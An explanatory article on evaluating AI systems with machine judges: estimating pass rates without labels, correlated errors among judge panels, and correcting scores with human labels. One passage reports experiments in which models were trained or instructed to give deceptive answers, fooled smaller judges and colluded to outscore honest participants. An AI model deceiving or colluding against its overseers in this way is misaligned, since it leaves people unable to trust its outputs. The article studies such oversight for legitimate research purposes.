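Suppose 70% of answers are good and the judges have J values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Then v is 0.21, and the developer, who sees only verdicts, would find these values:

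- c₁₂ = 0.21 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.1176
- c₁₃ = 0.21 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.1008
- c₂₃ = 0.21 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.0882
- T = 0.21 × (−0.4) × 0.336 = −0.0282

To recover θ, the developer combines them so that the unknown J values cancel:

r = T² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / v ≈ 0.762

Because (1 − 2θ)² equals 1 − 4v, this gives v = 1/(r + 4) = 0.21, so the pass rate θ is either 0.3 or 0.7. If all three judges do better than chance, a negative T means 1 − 2θ is negative, so θ is 0.7. The first judge's J is the square root of c₁₂c₁₃/(vc₂₃), which is 0.8, and the other two judges' J values are calculated the same way. Together with θ and J, each judge's overall pass rate then gives its sensitivity and specificity.

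Two judges aren't enough, because they give only three observed quantities (their two pass rates and one covariance) and there are five unknowns (θ and each judge's sensitivity and specificity).

### The mirror solution

The last step assumed that the judges do better than chance. Without that assumption, another solution fits equally well:

| | First solution | Mirror solution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good answers | 0.7 | 0.3 |
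| J of the three judges | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | −0.8, −0.7, −0.6 |
| Covariances | 0.1176, 0.1008, 0.0882 | 0.1176, 0.1008, 0.0882 |
| Third moment | 0.21 × (−0.4) × 0.336 = −0.0282 | 0.21 × 0.4 × (−0.336) = −0.0282 |

The covariances match because each depends on the product of two J values, and both change sign. The third moment matches because 1 − 2θ and the product of the three J values both change sign. The judges' pass rates match too. For example, if the first judge passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and 70% of answers are good, it passes 66% of all answers. In the mirror solution, it passes 10% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, and 30% of answers are good, so it still passes 66%.

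Every possible pattern of verdicts has the same probability under both solutions, so collecting more answers wouldn't help to choose between them. The mirror solution only swaps "good" and "bad". The verdicts divide the answers into two groups, but they don't show which group is the good one.

The developer therefore has to know from some other source that the judges do better than chance. Ameur and colleagues assume this of all three judges. Jaffe and colleagues assume it only of most of the judges, which is enough to choose between the two solutions.

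This assumption is safe for everyday questions but can fail on hard ones, as it did for Phi 4 on questions it had answered incorrectly itself. A benchmark that collects persuasive wrong answers could make the assumption fail for every judge at once.

A few human labels can be enough to choose between the two solutions, as long as the judges are good and the assumption of independent errors holds. A judge that is right 90% of the time under one solution is right 10% of the time under the other. If a person labelled five random answers, a judge that really is 90% accurate would match at least three of the labels 99% of the time.

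### When judges share mistakes

Independence here means that once we know whether an answer is good, one judge's mistake tells us nothing about whether another judge also made one. Suppose the three judges in the example are right on 90%, 85% and 80% of answers, whether the answers are good or bad. If the errors were independent, the first two would be wrong together on 1.5% of answers. Now suppose they share a blind spot and are wrong together on 4.5%, although each is still as accurate as before. Their covariance rises from 0.1176 to 0.1476, and the other quantities stay the same. The three-judge formulas then give these results:

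| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good answers | 70% | 68% |
| First judge's balanced accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Second judge's balanced accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Third judge's balanced accuracy | 80% | 76% |

The pass rate changes only a little, but the estimates overstate the accuracy of the two judges that share a blind spot and understate the accuracy of the third. A developer who used these estimates to choose or weight judges would favour the two that make the same mistakes.

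Judges can make the same mistakes even if they have nothing in common, because some answers are harder to grade than others. If two judges are each right on 95% of easy answers and 65% of hard ones, and half the answers are hard, their overall accuracy is 80% and they will both be wrong on 6.25% of all answers. Two independent judges with the same overall accuracy would both be wrong on 4%. Ameur and colleagues therefore apply the formulas separately to groups of similar cases, such as runs of similar length.

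Judges' errors also often seem to be correlated beyond what item difficulty explains. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors left a panel of nine models worth about two independent ones.

In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, shared errors led to an estimated pass rate of 0.502 when the true rate was 0.525. In another, the average error grew from 0.0085 to 0.0343 as dependence increased, while estimates that used human labels on a random 10% of cases stayed within 0.01 on average. An error of three percentage points may be tolerable when a developer needs only a rough measure of a system's quality, but it could easily reverse the order of two close competitors.

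Some methods try to model the dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) includes terms for pairs of judges that tend to agree, so that a shared mistake doesn't count twice. Ameur and colleagues instead report a range of pass rates for a stated limit on dependence. In their first simulation, the range that allowed for the actual dependence included the true value but was very wide, from 0.413 to 0.597. The limit has to come from human labels or some other outside source, because it can't be worked out from the same three judges' verdicts.

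Without any limit, the verdicts are consistent with every pass rate from 0% to 100%, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. The judges might all respond only to something unrelated to quality, such as an answer's length. Good and bad answers would then receive the same mix of verdicts, and the developer would see that mix whatever share of the answers was good. This can happen even if the judges agree with one another almost perfectly. Assuming that good answers pass at least as often as bad ones doesn't help, because in this case they pass equally often.

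Outside knowledge of accuracy does help, even if it is rough. If a judge passes a share w of all answers, its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, Chen and colleagues show that

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. Take the judge that passes 66% of answers, and suppose an earlier audit on similar material showed that its sensitivity and specificity are both at least 85%. The true pass rate is then between 60% and 78%. This range holds however the judge's errors relate to those of other judges, but it depends on the audit still applying to the new answers. An audit of one system's answers may not apply to another's.

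The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that answers fall into a few distinct classes, such as good and bad. *AGORA* (2026) points out that this is wrong when quality varies continuously, as it probably does for a travel blog post. In that case, part of the method's error remains no matter how many answers the judges grade.

### Ranking systems and weighting judges

Often a developer only wants to know which system is better. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the quality of systems and the reliability of judges together from pairwise comparisons. In their model, the probability that judge k prefers system i to system j is

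1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the systems' quality scores and γₖ is how sharply the judge distinguishes between them. A judge with a γ near zero chooses almost at random, and the method gives its verdicts little weight.

The mirror solution appears here too, because reversing the sign of every s and every γ reverses the ranking but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Xu, Tan and colleagues rule this out by requiring every γ to be positive. They also assume that judges err independently, and warn that γ doesn't measure objective correctness. A judge gets a high γ for clearly favouring the systems that the combined verdicts rank highly, so a group of judges with the same bias could all look reliable.

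The method worked well where it could be compared with human votes. On data from Chatbot Arena, its ranking of 20 systems had a correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, against 0.9699 when all ten judges counted equally. It ranked GPT-4 first, up from third under equal weighting. The gain is useful but small, because equal weighting was already close to the human ranking. The systems in the test date from 2023.

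### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Economists developed peer prediction to get honest reports, such as product reviews, from people when nobody can check the reports. It avoids asking a judge which answer is better. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts the method to language models.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read earns points if it made the other answer easier to predict. For participant s, the score is

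Sₛ = Σₜ Σⱼ [log Prⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Prⱼ(Aₜ)]

where Aₛ is that participant's answer, Aₜ is the answer to be predicted, and the sums run over the participants and the experts j. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so the expert doesn't have to write a verdict. If reading Aₛ doubles the probability of Aₜ from 0.2 to 0.4, the participant earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it halves the probability to 0.1, the participant loses the same amount.

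The idea is that a good answer helps predict the other answers, including the bad ones. Someone who has solved a difficult problem can often guess where others will go wrong more easily than someone who got it wrong can guess the correct solution.

The main theorem assumes that each participant privately believes some answer, and that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree on how likely every combination of private answers is. Under these assumptions, honesty by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which means that no participant can expect a higher score by lying if all the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

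This guarantee has limits. Honest participants report what they believe, so if they all believed the same falsehood, they would have no reason to correct it. The mirror solution is also an equilibrium. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert expected this, their answers would predict one another just as well and earn the same scores. Finally, the theorem assumes that participants try to maximise their scores, which may not be true of a model that hasn't been trained on those scores.

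Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, since models learn from different data. A second theorem allows priors to differ if the participants and experts are random draws from one population and their beliefs don't differ too widely. Honesty is then nearly optimal when both groups are large enough. For a multiple-choice question with four options, if the theorem's two limits on the variation in beliefs are both 1, about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts are enough to be 95% sure that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Smaller groups may also be enough in practice, because the theorem doesn't give the minimum. But the experiments used only a handful of models, so their results have to be judged without the theorem's guarantee.

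Those results are partly encouraging. The questions came from 85 subjects, and the researchers used the known answers only to check the method. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers and then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The expert had 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many. Retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters.

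In another experiment, the participants were copies of one model, some instructed to be honest and others to deceive. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing at telling them apart when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, even beyond a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads because it can't solve the problem itself, so a participant that gives a misleading answer is penalised more.

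The method was much less dependable in other conditions. Its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method is also vulnerable to collusion. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers could still score higher in some of those cases.

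The choice of expert can even reverse the scores, so that wrong answers tend to score higher. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. A developer who skipped that step could choose the larger expert and be unable to detect the mistake from the scores alone.

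## Does agreement among several machine judges replace a human check?

Developers often have several models grade the same answer and accept the majority verdict. Agreement makes an error unlikely only if the judges tend to make different mistakes. Language models often make the same ones, even when different companies built them, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

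### Why independent mistakes cancel out

The case for majority voting goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each judge is right about 70% of answers and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With nine judges, the majority is right 90.1% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. The judges make mistakes on different answers, so those who are right usually outvote those who are wrong.

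Judges can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even voters in a secret ballot may share evidence, concepts or methods, which make their votes correlate. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider the extreme case. As a jury with identical evidence grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually below 100%.

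Suppose one answer in five is misleading, perhaps because it is wrong but well written. Each judge grades 80% of ordinary answers correctly and 30% of misleading ones, which is still 70% overall. A majority vote of nine judges then grades about 98% of the ordinary answers correctly but only 10% of the misleading ones, or 80% overall. More judges wouldn't help, because a larger panel is even more likely to be wrong about the misleading answers.

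Language models are probably in a similar position, because they learn from much of the same text and developers train them by similar methods.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three main datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if its answer differed from the most common label.

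On 1,000 items from the first dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts this into an effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation. If a single judge's errors have variance σ², the average of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. The average of k correlated judges has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Setting the two equal gives the formula. For the nine judges,

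9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of judges with this average correlation would count as only about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, including these 29, so a unanimous verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time.

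Some of these mistakes are debatable, since 36 of the 51 items were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. Nine votes is also too high a standard. Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item, and the panels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, because even independent voters tend to make the same mistakes on contentious items. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

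The panel also did no better than its best member, except by a negligible margin on the first dataset. RewardBench, in the last row, asks judges to pick the better of two answers, so it is the closest to ordinary machine judging:

| | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Second dataset (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
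| Third dataset (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The Dawid–Skene method lowered accuracy on the first dataset to 70.7%, and weighting judges by their accuracy on human-labelled items raised it only to 72.2%. Kohli also tried weights based on how the judges' errors correlate, which raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on the third dataset to 86.2%. The best stable result closed about 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A weighted vote can't recover the right label if all nine judges missed it, and when most of the judges share a mistake, their votes look much like they do when most are right.

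Judges from different companies also made correlated errors. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603, and a panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Newer models gave much the same result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also measured how closely the judges' mix of labels matched the mix that people gave, and found that the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. These are all classification tasks, and the correlation could differ when judges grade essays or long reports.

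### Why judges overrate weaker models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A better judge makes fewer mistakes, but other good models are more likely to share them. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two good models could both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

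Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate more accurate ones. Three questions are enough to show why:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | True score | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B | C | | |
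| Judge's own answer | A | B | D | 2 of 3 | |
| Weaker model | A | C | D | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Stronger model | A | B | C | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The weaker model gets credit on question 3 for making the same mistake as the judge. The stronger model loses credit there for being right. The judge gives both the same score, although one answered three times as many questions correctly. In general,

judged score − true score = (share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the judge is wrong)

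A weak model is seldom right where the judge is wrong, so the first term is usually larger than the second. The second term is usually larger when the model is much stronger than the judge.

A correct reference answer removes this particular problem, as it did for GPT-4o on the finance questions. Without one, something similar happens even when judges read full written answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges graded answers to difficult questions without a reference. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

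Adding judges doesn't correct grading errors if they all get the same questions wrong. A new model that can answer questions the whole panel can't is the most likely to lose credit, and it is often the model developers most want to measure.

### When judges agree with one another but not with people

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each assessment used one of three prompts: a plain prompt, one with an expert's step-by-step method, or one based on the Court's official guide. Three senior law students and three machine judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then rated how thoroughly each assessment covered the four steps of the legal test, compared with the Court's own reasoning.

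The judges agreed with one another much more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). But each judge's correlation with the students' average rating ranged only from 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges follow a pattern the models share and can't replace human raters.

The students' average may also be too noisy for anything to correlate with it strongly. If we treat alpha (0.09) as the correlation between two students, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three students a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then be expected to correlate with that average at only √0.23, or 0.48. Dividing the judges' correlations by 0.48 to correct for this noise gives 0.33 to 0.69, so not all of them are weak.

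A student might not agree with the other students any better than the judges do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's agreement with a pooled human label against a matched human baseline, and found that human raters led the judges overall on three benchmarks when compared fairly. In the court study, an alpha of 0.09 would imply that one student correlates with the average of the other two at about 0.12, below all three judges' figures. This estimate is rough because differences in raters' strictness lower alpha but don't affect a correlation.

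Raina and colleagues give another reason for the students' low alpha. The students nearly always gave high marks, and 87% of their ratings were within one point of each other, so there was little variation for alpha to measure. But this narrow range also lowers the judges' correlation with the students, which weakens the evidence against the judges. The judges also agreed poorly with each other on conciseness, with an alpha of 0.08, against 0.11 for the students.

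The study therefore can't distinguish a shared bias from noisy human ratings. More raters per case would help, as would having the students rate some cases twice. On the narrower question of which prompt worked best, the judges and students agreed, ranking the expert's method first and the plain prompt last.

When people agree closely, noise in their ratings is much less likely to explain why a machine judge disagrees with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their ratings correlated at 0.967 on average. A judge whose scores differ substantially from ratings like these is probably measuring something other than what the people rated.

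### When a panel is still worth having

A panel seldom beats its best member by much. In *SLMJury* (2026), the most accurate of ten three-judge panels reached 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. But finding the best judge takes human labels. A developer without them might choose a poor judge, and a panel gives some protection against that. In Kohli's first dataset, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and their majority vote reached 72.0%.

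Panels can help more when judges give marks on a scale and have a good reference answer. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites an earlier study in which combining three models raised agreement with expert marks, measured by weighted kappa, by up to 0.15 over the best of the three alone. One likely reason is that some judges are stricter than others, and averaging reduces the effect of those differences. Averaging can also reduce a judge's bias toward its own model family.

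Which judges are on a panel matters more than how many there are. When Li and colleagues replaced up to two of the five or seven most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes, the majority vote's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found less bias on sentiment and toxicity ratings when panels varied the prompt and the rating scale as well as the model.

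A panel can also show how confident to be in each verdict. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) used human-labelled or otherwise verified comparisons to convert the votes of many judges into probabilities. Keeping all the judges usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate, because disagreement from the weaker judges helped to identify difficult items. But a large panel can need many labels. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 patterns of votes, and estimating a probability for each pattern takes far more data than giving each judge a weight. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) found that the simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons.

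Developers can use disagreement among the judges to decide which answers people should check first. In Kohli's first dataset, the majority verdict was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the others. But if people had checked only the 681 disputed items, they would have missed all 29 items that the judges unanimously got wrong.

Judges can agree on a wrong verdict much more often than their separate error rates suggest. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) made true statements false by changing a number or a name. Three small judges without reference material unanimously accepted the statements with a false number 3.13 times as often as independent errors would predict, and those with a false name 18.13 times as often. When the same judges received trusted references, they never unanimously accepted a false statement. Without such references, people need to check a random sample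 of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones.

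## How many human labels does a trustworthy score need?

The same random sample of human labels that exposes a panel's shared mistakes can also correct its scores. The number of labels needed depends on how precise the score must be and how closely the judge's verdicts track the labels. Developers often use labels only to approve the judge. They report, for example, that it agrees with people 85% of the time, and then publish its uncorrected scores.

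### What 85% agreement leaves open

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show how little an agreement rate guarantees. A judge that passes a bad answer raises the system's score, and one that fails a good answer lowers it, so

judge bias = (share of answers that are bad but pass) − (share that are good but fail)

A judge that agrees with human labels on 85% of answers is wrong about the other 15%. If all its mistakes go the same way, its score will be 15 points too high or too low. Suppose system A gets 70% of answers right and system B gets 45%. If the judge wrongly fails 15% of A's answers and wrongly passes 15% of B's, A will score 55% and B 60%, even though the judge agreed with people on 85% of each system's answers.

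In the worst case, a judge with 85% agreement can't rank two systems less than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and a judge would need more than 99% agreement to guarantee the right order for two models 2 points apart. Most judges will do better than the worst case, and if a judge had the same bias for every system, its ranking would be correct.

But the bias often depends on how good the system is. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each system's answers with its own, and it knows the right answer to 80. Two better systems get those 80 right and some others as well:

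| | Truly correct | Correct according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 100 |
| Better system | 85 | 95 |
| Best system | 95 | 85 |

If a judge grades systems against its own answers, and every system is right wherever the judge is right, then each extra question a system gets right is one where it disagrees with the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge then exactly reverses the systems' ranking. Real systems miss some questions that the judge gets right, and on questions with more than two options, a system and the judge can give different wrong answers. When Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of them correct, served as the key for ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

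Significance tests on the raw scores don't solve the problem. Arawjo (2026) simulated such tests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias toward one system comes out as statistically significant.

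### Correcting the score with the judge's error rates

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to machine judges. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge passes some of the good answers and some of the bad ones:

judged pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

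Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (judged pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 55% of a system's answers. The corrected rate is (0.55 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 50%. If 500 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes 450 of them and 100 of the 500 bad ones, for a total of 550, or 55%.

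The denominator is J, the measure of judge quality from the three-judge method. Dividing by it magnifies any error in the other figures, by a factor of 1.4 when J is 0.7 and of 5 when J is 0.2. People also have to label answers to estimate the sensitivity and specificity, which offsets much of the labelling the judge saves. In the example, the judge is right 85% of the time. Suppose people label 200 random answers, about half of them good, and the judge grades so many that its pass rate is practically exact. The corrected score then has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points from the 200 labels alone, so using the judge has saved no labels.

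Current models give similar results. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check one another's multiple-choice answers, giving 56 system-judge pairs. They compared the number of human labels this correction needs with the number needed to measure the system directly. The judge saved labels in only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. After counting the cost of running the judge, those 6 pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

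Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would take four times as many human labels as using no judge. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been right almost as often. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and using that judge cut the number of labels needed by about a third.

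### Correcting the score with the judge's average error

These poor results are partly due to the correction, which uses human labels only to estimate how often the judge errs, although the labels are also direct evidence of how good the system is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the trade-off between a noisy estimate from a few human labels and a biased one from many judge verdicts.

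Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines the two. People label n randomly chosen answers, and the judge grades those and N others:

corrected score = (judge's average on the N others) + (average of label minus verdict on the n labelled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 62% of 5,000 answers. On another 200 answers, which people also grade, the judge passes 60% and people pass 52%. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected score is 54%. The human labels alone would have given 52%. The corrected score is higher because the judge passed a smaller share of the labelled answers, which were therefore probably a little worse than the rest. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the labels measure the judge's bias on this system.

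A bad judge can still make the estimate noisier. A refined version called PPI++ therefore gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected score = label average + λ × (judge's average on the N others − judge's average on the n labelled answers)

With λ at 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ at 1 the result is the same as before. A weight of ½ would give 53% in the example. The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and labels. With that weight and many judged answers, each label does the work of

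1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. If ρ is 0.6, this is 1 / 0.64, or 1.56, so 200 labels do the work of about 312. For the judge that saved nothing under Rogan–Gladen, ρ² is 0.495 and the gain is almost twofold. In general, when the labels are a random sample, the Rogan–Gladen gain works out at ρ² / (1 − ρ²), which is exactly one less than the PPI gain. It beats using the labels alone only if ρ² is above one half.

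The agreement rate is a poor guide to ρ. If a judge passes 90% of answers at random and the system it grades is right 90% of the time, the judge's verdicts will be correct on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and its average score will be exactly right. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good, so ρ is 0 and the judge saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can be useless in this way at any agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

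With few labels, the estimates of λ and of the judge's bias are unreliable. Arawjo's software gives no statistics with fewer than 15 labels. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 (a gain of 1.67) and too poor to use if it is below 0.2 (a gain of 1.25). Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias in return for less noise by restricting the judge's error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. It helped most when labels were scarce.

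### Why a judge can at best halve the labels for a frontier system

For pass-or-fail scores, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and labels, and not the content of the questions, can do better than PPI with the best weight. Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true score. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision, however many answers it grades.

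The judge from the earlier example shows why. When the system is right 90% of the time, the judge agrees with the labels on 89% of answers, so the theorem applies. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge wrongly fails 90 of the 900 good ones and rightly fails 80 of the 100 bad ones, so more than half of its failing verdicts are mistakes. The gain drops from almost 2 to 1.45, although the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. As systems improve, a judge has to improve too to keep saving the same share of labels.

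The theorem assumes that people label a simple random sample, and labelling a larger share of some groups of answers than others may do slightly better. The theorem also doesn't cover biased methods such as Shen and colleagues'. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of plain verdicts helps, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar twofold limit for PPI in that case.

The important exception is work that is easier to judge than to do. The theorem compares how often the judge grades correctly with how often the system answers correctly, and the judge can be far more accurate, such as when it has a reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, each human label could be worth up to four. LongDS-Bench seems to be such a case. Its judge agreed with people on about 94% of answers, adjusted for how the auditors chose their sample, while the best system scored 48%.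 The sensitivity and specificity from that audit imply a ρ² of about 0.75, which would make each human label worth about four. This estimate may be too high, because the annotators and the judge had the same reference answers.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain from a judge that gave plain verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Better judges aren't enough to avoid the limit, since developers use newer judges to grade newer systems.

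### From a margin of error to a number of labels

These results make it possible to estimate how many labels a score needs. For a system that is right about half the time, the usual formula for a random sample gives the first column below. The other columns divide it by the gain from a judge, assuming that the judge grades a very large number of answers:

| 95% margin of error | Labels with no judge | With ρ = 0.6 | With a twofold gain |
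|---|---|---|---|
| ±7 points | 196 | 125 | 98 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 246 | 192 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 683 | 534 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 | 1,201 |

These figures are for one system. A small benchmark may have too few questions for any amount of labelling to reach the narrower margins.

When the judge grades only a limited number of answers, the developer needs somewhat more labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many. If the target precision would take n* labels without a judge, and the judge grades N answers in total, the number of labels needed is

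n = N n* (1 − ρ²) / (N − n* ρ²)

Suppose n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70. With 400 judged answers, people must label 92 of them, and with 2,000 they must label 65. Even with unlimited judging, the number never falls below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. The developer has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will have too few labels.

People can also label more answers of the kinds that the judge grades badly. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for one half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 for the other. Labelling 33 answers from the first half and 61 from the second gives the precision of 200 labels. Sampling both halves at the same rate would take 101 labels instead of 94, so the saving is small. The largest saving in Kim's examples was 12.9%. A bad split wastes many more labels than a good one saves. Labelling 150 answers from the first half and 45 from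 the second takes 195 labels and gives no more precision than the 94.

Grouping answers before sampling them for labelling can reduce error even without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model said it was. When they divided 200 labels among the groups in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Dividing the labels equally among the groups raised the error to 4.6 points, because most of the answers were in a few large groups.

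### Why error rates don't carry over to a new system

PPI needs new labels for every system. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, a developer can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and safely reuse them only if the judge's error rates are the same for every system, as Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

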